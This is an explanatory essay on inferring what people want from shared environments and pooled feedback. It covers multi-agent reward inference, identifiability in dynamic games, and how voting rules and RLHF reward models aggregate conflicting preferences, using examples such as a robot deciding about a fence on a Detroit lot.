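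One set of tests used randomly generated three-player games with 512 states and five actions. There were four players, who could form four different groups of three. Another test used a small version of the video game *Overcooked*, with 3,420 states, in which three chefs worked in pairs. One liked delivering meals, one liked cooking them, and one liked both. All were slightly antisocial, with altruism between −0.25 and 0, and could block each other from using the pot. The table gives the errors, scaled so that random guessing would give an error of 1. The total amount of data was the same whether it came from one group or several.

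| | Several groups | One group |
|---|---|---|
| Random games, altruism (policy-first) | 0.024 | 0.352 |
| Random games, altruism (direct) | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Kitchen, altruism (policy-first) | 0.008 | 0.076 |
| Kitchen, intrinsic rewards (policy-first) | 0.016 | 0.225 |
| Kitchen, partner's welfare (policy-first) | 0.025 | 0.330 |

The last row comes from a further test, in which Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI that used the inferred rewards and whose altruism they could set. They compared how well its human-like partner did with how well the partner would have done beside an AI that knew the true rewards. When their method had data from all three pairs, the partner did almost exactly as well with either AI at every level of altruism, although the method had learned only from antisocial chefs. With MAMQL, an earlier method that saw one pair, the partner did no better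 as the AI's altruism was raised, and sometimes did worse, because the AI was trying to help with goals the partner didn't have.

In the random games, the direct method did nearly as well with one group as with several. By the theorem, one group isn't enough in principle to determine the rewards, but a method that starts with reasonable guesses about them and a correct assumption about how the players choose can still come close. The direct method was less reliable in four-player games and too slow to try in the kitchen.

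All of these tests used simulated players, who followed the noisy equilibrium that the theory assumes, knew one another's rewards, and were equally altruistic towards everyone. Real flatmates may be generous to friends and spiteful to rivals. The method also assumes that a person wants the same things in every group, and Hubner's comparison of Dutch couples with single people gives some reason to doubt that.

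### How different do the conditions have to be?

Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, work out how many conditions an observer needs to identify payoffs. They consider a firm that repeatedly decides whether to enter a market where it has a rival. The firm's choices reflect both its current profit and its future prospects, and the observer sees only an average over what the rival tends to do. A firm that does well when the rival stays out and badly when the rival enters may therefore look the same as a firm unaffected by the rival.

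To separate these cases, the observer must see the rival follow several different strategies. If there are M states and K numbers describe how the firm's profit depends on the rival in each of them, she needs at least

(MK − 1) / (M − 1)

strategies, rounded up. For the smallest game, with two states and a rival who is either in or out, the answer is three. If profits can depend on the rival's actions in any way at all, she must also see the market under two different sets of rules for how actions change its state. More variety of one kind can't make up for a lack of the other.

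Even with enough conditions, the observer learns little if they are nearly the same. A rival who enters with probability 0.500, 0.501 and 0.502 has followed three strategies, but learning anything from the differences would take an enormous amount of data. Liu and Lin calculate that if the rival's behaviour varies a tenth as much, the observer needs about 100 times as much data, or about 10,000 times as much if the firm's profit depends on what two rivals do in combination.

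They applied this to American airline routes, to see how much American's decisions could reveal about its attitude to competition from Southwest. Southwest was active in 95.4 percent of the 2,204 combinations of route and quarter they examined, so there was hardly any evidence of what American did without it. Even for the effect that was easiest to estimate, the range of possible values was 52.7 units wide, while all of American's observed behaviour covered 8.9 units on the same scale. Narrowing the range to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much information. The same difficulty arises with any powerful party that is nearly always present, such as U.S. Steel in Gary, where residents had little chance to show how they would behave without the company.

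The observer may only need to recover rewards that are good enough to act on. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) set this goal in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* and call it strategic identifiability. In their main example, a ranger chooses a patrol, and then a poacher decides where to go. The ranger only needs an estimate of what the poacher values that leads her to a patrol nearly as good as the one she would choose with full knowledge.

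Even this can be impossible for an observer who only watches. A ranger who always patrols the same way learns only how the poacher responds to that patrol, and two poachers who respond to it identically may respond differently to another. Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games no amount of such data is enough. They therefore have the ranger vary her patrols, choosing those from which she would learn most about the poacher. Her remaining loss then halves each time she collects about four times as many observations, and no method can improve on that rate. In a simulated anti-poaching test, this approach roughly matched or beat five alternatives, including some that had data from players already in equilibrium.

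These experiments require an observer who can change the conditions. A ranger can alter her route, but someone studying an old city can't remove its largest employer for a year to see what the residents do.

### The probability of a final state

All these methods start from a record of what people did, but someone who walks into a shared room sees only how people left it. The formula below, which does not come from the literature, extends to several people the one that Shah and colleagues used for Alice. Their formula adds up the probabilities of every past that could have left the room as the robot finds it.

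For n people with reward weights θ₁ to θₙ, the probability of the final state s₀ becomes

p(s₀ | θ₁, …, θₙ) = Σ q(e) × [Σ p(past | e)].

To use it, an observer needs a rule for which patterns of joint behaviour, e, could result from those rewards. The rule might be bargaining, as in the collective household model, or some kind of equilibrium. She also needs a selection rule, q(e), which gives the probability that people settled into each of these patterns. The sum in brackets runs over all pasts of T steps that end in s₀, as in RLSP, but each past now includes everybody's actions. With only one person, there is one pattern of behaviour, q is 1, and the formula is the same as RLSP's.

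The selection rule can matter more than the rewards. Suppose two hunters with a precision of 5 make a single trip, and we find hare bones at their camp. They may both like hare best, in which case we would almost certainly find hare bones. Or they may have the payoffs of the real stag hunt and have hunted hare because each expected the other to.

If hunters with those payoffs settle on stag nine times out of ten, the chance that they would leave hare bones is about 10 percent. (This ignores the equilibrium in which they hunt stag 17 percent of the time, because a small change in either hunter's habits would lead both away from it.) Hare bones are then ten times as likely if the hunters prefer hare, so finding them is fairly strong evidence of that preference. If such hunters settle on hare nine times out of ten, the chance of hare bones is about 89 percent, and finding them is almost no evidence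 of what the hunters prefer. The two calculations assume the same tastes and differ only in the local custom, which we can't infer from the bones.

The number of unknowns also grows quickly. With ten features, RLSP has to find ten weights for Alice, while three flatmates have 30. If the flatmates are in equilibrium, each may also have a different precision, which adds three unknowns. If there are three possible equilibria, the selection rule adds two more, for a total of 35. This assumes that the observer knows who lived there, for how long, what each of them could do, and what each believed about the others. It also assumes that she can find every equilibrium for every set of rewards she considers, although finding even one may be too hard.

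Bargaining has fewer possible outcomes, but it hides more. Suppose the flatmates always choose the joint plan that maximises the weighted sum of their rewards, with any noise affecting the plan as a whole. If their bargaining weights are w₁, w₂ and w₃, then the group acts as though the weight on each feature were

w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + w₃θ₃.

That is one number per feature, so the group behaves exactly like a single imaginary person with ten weights. The final state depends on the 30 reward weights and the bargaining weights only through those ten numbers. The observer therefore can't recover each flatmate's preferences, however much the room contains and however long she studies it. A flatmate with no bargaining power has no effect on the room, so any preferences we attribute to her will fit equally well.

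As with Ruth's and Sam's clothes, it helps if some features matter to only one person. If only Lena plays the piano, a piano in the living room is evidence about Lena, though we can't tell from the piano alone whether she loves it or just gets her way easily.

A brief search found no published method that calculates this probability for several people with separate rewards, though some methods come close to parts of it. *MA-UITD* (2026) attaches each agent's rewards to the states that result from everyone's actions, as RLSP does with Alice's room, but it needs a record of those actions. *DIML* (2026) instead infers the shared rule that turns people's actions into payoffs. This might help with the bargaining rule, but the method learns from the history of how people adjusted to one another.

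The closest method is one that Goktas and colleagues designed for incomplete records, such as totals that don't show who did what. It searches for payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the observations on average. A method from the same paper predicted prices in the Spanish electricity market better than a standard statistical forecast. But the method for incomplete records uses many observations, and it has no rule for choosing among the payoffs and equilibria that fit them. Given many camps with hare bones, it might infer that the hunters preferred hare or that they would rather have had stag, depending on where its search began.

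## What should an AI system conclude from surroundings that many people shaped?

A robot that can't recover everyone's preferences from a shared place still has to decide what to do there. Suppose Detroit uses a robot to tidy vacant lots, and one lot has a worn path across it and a broken fence along one side. Somebody wanted to walk there despite somebody else's wish to stop them. The robot could mend the fence, remove it or leave it alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to make such decisions, and they disagree about how much the robot should learn from the lot itself.

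### Leave alone what people maintain

The most cautious policy is to do the job while disturbing as little as possible of what people have made or looked after. Shah and colleagues think this makes sense because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so acting is more likely to make things worse than doing nothing.

A cautious robot does not need to know who cares about an object, or why. Suppose that moving something would save the robot 1 unit of trouble but do 20 units of harm if anyone cares about it. The robot should leave it alone unless the probability that anyone cares is below about 5 percent. Leaving an object alone by mistake is also fairly easy to correct, because people can still take down a fence that the robot left standing.

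The main objection is that caution protects whoever already got their way. The lot's owner can pay someone to mend the fence every spring, while the walkers can only keep walking, so the fence may look better cared for than the path. The calculation above also includes only people who would mind a change. If the fence adds ten minutes to somebody's daily walk, leaving it in place also inconveniences that person, who may have left no trace for the robot to find.

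Shah and colleagues' idea of separating background conditions that everyone shares from each person's own task would help here. The robot would ignore the tasks and act on

background conditions + λ × instructions,

where λ sets how much the instructions count. A robot in Mira and Tom's flat would then keep the pipes from freezing without treating 21 degrees as something that everybody wants.

Shah and colleagues left this idea for future work, and it has a weakness in contested places because people can behave alike without wanting the same thing. The landowner and tenant who divided ten sacks of grain both followed a custom that split them seven to three, so the robot might wrongly infer that both wanted the unequal split.

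Caution is easier to justify if it applies only to what the robot does on its own initiative. Walking around the broken fence favours the owner less than mending it would, and much less than stopping residents who came to remove it. The robot can leave the fence alone without concluding that anybody wants it there, but it would need a much better reason to defend the fence.

### Learn from people rather than institutions

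The robot could instead pay less attention to fences and rules and more to individual residents. The argument is that collective rules exist largely so that people who want different things can get along, so the rules need to reflect very little of what each person wants. For example, when one computer opens a connection to another over the internet, the second has to acknowledge the first one's opening message. Engineers adopted that rule because it makes communication possible, and studying it wouldn't show what people like to write to each other.

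Groups may also pursue conflicts that their members would have no reason to start alone. Suppose 100 people each have 100 units of food, and anyone can spend 1 unit to destroy 10 of somebody else's. Doing this leaves a person with a slightly smaller share of all the food, so she gains nothing even if she only cares about being ahead. But if the same people form two equal teams, a team that spends 1 unit to destroy 10 of its rival's raises its share from 50 to about 50.05 percent. An observer who inferred people's values from the teams' rules might find a hostility that few of the members would have shown on their own.

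However, individual preferences also depend on institutions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that the people around us influence our preferences, and that some of the norms involved are oppressive. A robot that studied the Saudi husbands one at a time would have seen most choose the gift card, partly because each man misjudged the others. Institutions may also contain useful knowledge that no individual has, if Hayek was right about how rules spread.

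Studying individuals is a good way to gather evidence, but even with perfect knowledge of every resident, the robot wouldn't know what to do about the fence, because the residents disagree. It would still need a way to settle the disagreement, and many institutions exist to do that.

### Follow the law

Through law, people have already negotiated a way to settle disagreements. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2022) proposed using it to align AI systems with people, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field that has grown around such proposals.

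The simplest approach is for an AI system to obey the rules that would apply to a person in its place, whether or not the law covers machines. It would make no fraudulent claims when selling a product, and it would respect copyright when building a website. The robot in Detroit would find out who owns the lot and whether the public has a right to cross it.

Where the rules are unclear, the system could borrow methods of legal interpretation, such as comparing a new case with earlier decisions. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) explains the need for such methods by comparing an AI system's training objective to a contract, which can never cover every situation. People manage with incomplete contracts because laws and customs fill the gaps.

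The best argument for using law is that the public has some control over it. Companies write most of the principles that guide today's chatbots, and Kolt and colleagues complain that the public has too little say in them. In a democracy, laws ideally come from open procedures that people accept as legitimate, and people who opposed a law can try to change it later.

The word "ideally" matters because powerful people also shape the law. American tariffs in 2017 gave garment workers' income more than twice the average weight, possibly because their industry lobbied. Before 1948, courts enforced racial covenants, so a law-abiding machine in Minneapolis would have had a legal reason not to help a Black family buy certain houses. The law can also leave out something that people mind strongly, as it did with Gary's smoke until 1962.

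These cases are a stronger argument against inferring people's values from laws than against obeying those laws. A robot can change the clocks in November without concluding that Americans like doing so. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound" that other standards should supplement. Covenants are a problem even for this modest view, because the law supported them when a better standard would have forbidden them.

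To obey the law, an AI system also has to determine which law applies. It might be the law of the place where the system operates, where its developer is based or where the people it affects live. Some crimes depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act offer some support for the approach, because they refer to the risk that an advanced model will do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. But Kolt and colleagues worry that broader institutional support is still lacking.

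### Ask everyone

The robot could also ask the residents what they want, or have them demonstrate it, and then choose whatever benefits them most in total. This has the advantage that its designers must decide openly how much each person counts. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this arrangement, in which a principal is a person on whose behalf the robot acts. A single principal wants the robot to learn her preferences accurately, but when there are several, each may gain by misleading it.

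Suppose a robot lets Mira and Tom each set the thermostat for a day and then keeps it at the average of their two settings. If they are honest, she chooses 18 degrees, he chooses 24, and the robot settles on 21. But if Tom expects Mira to choose 18, he can choose 30, and the average will be exactly the 24 he wants. Mira can exaggerate too. If the thermostat runs from 10 to 30 degrees, she ends up choosing 10, he chooses 30, and the robot settles on 20. That figure depends on the thermostat's range and would be the same if Tom's ideal were 23.

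A better formula can't remove the problem entirely. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that any procedure that allows more than two outcomes and gives no one person control will sometimes reward people for misrepresenting what they want. With some qualifications, the theorem also covers procedures that use chance. In one experiment by Fickinger and colleagues, a simulated person did best by being honest when the other person had similar tastes, but by misleading the robot when their tastes were very different. So people are most likely to mislead a robot when they disagree, which is also when it most needs accurate information.

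People are more honest when they have to live with the results of their own demonstrations. If Tom cares as much about the temperature on his day as about the robot's later setting, and his losses grow with the square of the distance from 24, his best choice drops from 30 degrees to 25.2. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the paper, proves a stronger result for cases with a limited number of options. If people care enough about the direct consequences of their demonstrations, honesty is everyone's best strategy, whatever the others do.

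The same paper discusses Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. They knew it was learning from them, and saying offensive things to it took very little effort.

Old footpaths have an advantage over surveys as evidence because the people who made them had to walk every step and had no reason to think that a robot would study the result. The advantage would shrink if a city announced that its robots protect well-used paths, because residents could then walk back and forth just to create one.

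### What pooled comparisons add up to

Companies often train chatbots on people's stated preferences, using a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same question and say which they prefer. A program then fits a reward model, which gives every answer a score r, so that the probability that someone prefers answer a to answer b is as close as possible to

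exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))).

RLSP uses this formula for Alice's choices when she has two options. The formula treats all the comparisons as though one slightly erratic person had made them, but they come from many people, who may differ in ways that nobody recorded. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these differences hidden context.

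They prove that, in these circumstances, the reward model ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by their total points. With three options, each voter gives 2 points to her favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair comes up equally often, and a model that can give any option any score.

Suppose the robot in Detroit asks five residents to compare three plans for the lot but doesn't record who they are. Three of the residents walk across the lot every day, and the other two live next door.

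| | Three walkers | Two neighbours | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the fence | First | Last | 6 |
| Mend it and add a gate | Second | First | 7 |
| Mend it without a gate | Last | Second | 2 |

The reward model gives the gate the highest score, although removing the fence would beat it by three votes to two if those were the only options. The gate scores highest because all five residents prefer it to a solid fence, while the two neighbours rank removing the fence last.

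The fitted scores are about 1.24 for removing the fence, 1.55 for the gate and 0 for the solid fence. They imply that 42 percent of residents prefer removing the fence over the gate, but the true figure is 60 percent. The model can't match all three comparisons at once, so it exactly matches each option's average win rate across its two comparisons instead. Those averages are 60 percent for removing the fence, 70 percent for the gate and 20 percent for the solid fence.

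The gate may well be the better plan, because nobody ranks it last. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note that Borda count favours broadly acceptable options over divisive ones. Critics say it therefore also favours bland ones.

But it doesn't reliably protect minorities. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students about college and learns from its users. Suppose 80 percent of them come from richer families and find information about grants for poorer students slightly annoying, so they each lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot includes it. The other 20 percent each gain 10 units. The information does more good than harm, but most students prefer an answer without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

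The ranking also depends on which options people compared. Suppose the robot adds three more versions of the open path that differ only in their surface, which no resident cares about. Each version of the open path now wins 54 percent of its contests on average, while the gate wins 52 percent, so the open path comes first although no resident has changed her mind. This is a practical problem for chatbots, which can produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but somebody has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

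Some companies first reduce the votes on each pair of options to the majority's choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. The open path would then win in Detroit, even without the extra versions, so what looks like data cleaning changes whose preference prevails.

Residents who understood the method could also influence the result. If two of the walkers falsely said they preferred a solid fence to a gate, the gate would fall to 5 points and the open path would win with 6.

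### Training data as a shared environment

A collection of comparisons is like a room that many people have used. The system that learns from it usually sees the combined result without knowing who wanted what. People who contribute more comparisons shape more of that result. The text that language models learn from before any human feedback is also a shared environment. Stańczak and colleagues cite evidence that the models mostly reflect Western values because most of that text comes from Western sources.

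Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when conflicting judgments are combined in one dataset. They used comparisons that Anthropic had gathered for training chatbots. In half the comparisons, people had chosen the more helpful answer, and in the other half, the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave the models prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

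| Reward model trained on | Preferred the harmful answer | Matched people's judgments of helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, without labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, with a pessimistic score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The model in the last row estimated a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range was wide for answers that some judgments favoured and others opposed. When the researchers ranked answers by a score near the bottom of that range, far fewer harmful answers came out ahead, and the model lost little accuracy on helpfulness. It also detected a hidden disagreement in the combined data without labels showing which comparisons were which.

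The experiment mixed two instructions, not two groups of people with opposed interests. A pessimistic score also suits harmful requests better than most political disputes. If one side strongly dislikes the open path and the other strongly dislikes the fence, both plans will score low. The system can then report that people disagree, but the low scores don't settle which plan to choose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always use anonymous comparisons alone to identify the option that would do the most good in total. If half the residents choose the gate and half choose the open path, they may be two determined camps or all be indifferent and answering at random. Asking each resident about two similar pairs would help, because people with firm views would give matching answers, while indifferent people's answers would match only about half the time. Halpern and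 colleagues report that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover how preferences vary across a population. As in the studies of flatmates who live in different groups, it helps to know which observations come from the same person.

### Choose the voting rule deliberately

If training a chatbot already involves a kind of vote, its designers might as well choose the voting rule deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that designers should use social choice theory, the study of how groups make decisions, to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers.

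In one of their proposals, several people rank the same set of answers, and an explicit voting rule combines their rankings before the reward model is trained. In another, the system learns to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, then simulates a vote among a representative sample of them. This could correct for having asked too many people of one kind. Both methods would let outsiders see and criticise how the system treats disagreement.

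Reasonable voting rules can produce different results from the same votes. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which 23 voters rank three options: four rank them A > B > C, four A > C > B, nine B > C > A, four C > A > B, and two C > B > A.

| Rule | Final order |
|---|---|
| Borda count | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff, which repeatedly drops the option with the fewest first places | A, B, C |
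| Ranked pairs, which drops the narrowest majority from a cycle | B, C, A |

Every option wins under one of the rules. Under Borda count, C wins although 13 of the 23 voters prefer B to C. Arrow's theorem shows that no method has every property we might want, so designers have to decide which properties matter most. A company that chose the rule after seeing the votes could pick the winner.

The designers also don't have to pick a single winner. Halpern and colleagues describe maximal lotteries, which choose among options at random when majority preferences form a cycle. For the flatmates who keep moving the furniture, the sofa, desk and table would each have a one-in-three chance of getting the place by the window. If one option beats every other in a majority vote, as the open path does in Detroit, the lottery always picks it. A lottery makes more sense for a chatbot, which answers similar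 questions many times, than for a lot that can have only one fence.

A good rule can also fail when a reward model has to apply it. The model scores answers by their features, so changing the score of one answer changes the scores of others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, under standard training methods, this link can lead a model to rank an answer above one that everyone prefers.

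### Follow rules that suit the role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy combined preferences at all. They think each system should follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a personal assistant should respect its user's values without harming others. On this view, preferences are evidence about what people value.

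Much chatbot training already works partly this way, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. The people who compare answers usually judge which is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy. The two can differ. Most users might enjoy a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted stories, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the copyright holders might deserve a veto.

This approach is attractive mainly because people can often agree on a rule while disagreeing about outcomes. The walkers and neighbours in Detroit want different things, but they might all accept that a city robot should not open or close a route without giving notice and hearing objections. Nobody would have to compare one resident's gains with another's losses, and the robot would have only a few rules to follow.

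There is some evidence that people like compromises of the kind that agreement tends to produce. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, asked online participants to choose the best compromise among three health policies that affected three equal groups. In one scenario, the policies cut the average cost of a medical visit by these amounts:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product |
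|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Policy B | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Policy C | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

Policy B has the largest sum, but policy C has the largest product, which is the measure Nash used for bargaining. When the two measures disagreed, participants strongly preferred the policy with the larger product. But they were judging other people's gains, and the groups all started from the same position, so the result doesn't show that people would accept such a compromise when they had something to lose.

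Real negotiators rarely start as equals. Because the landowner has savings worth four sacks and his tenant has none, Nash's formula gives him seven of the ten sacks, the same share as under the unequal custom. If neither had savings, they would get five each. An AI system that follows whatever norms people would negotiate may therefore reproduce the inequalities they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise this danger and discuss requiring a fair starting position, or rules that nobody could reasonably reject, but they don't settle which agreements count as fair.

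People may also fail to agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each party run its own system if it hardly affects anyone else. That works for personal assistants but not for a single vacant lot. In other cases, they suggest following the rules people would have agreed to if they had negotiated. The AI system itself might have to work out what those rules are. When Moore and colleagues gave their scenarios to GPT-4 and other language models of the time, the models' choices differed substantially from people's.
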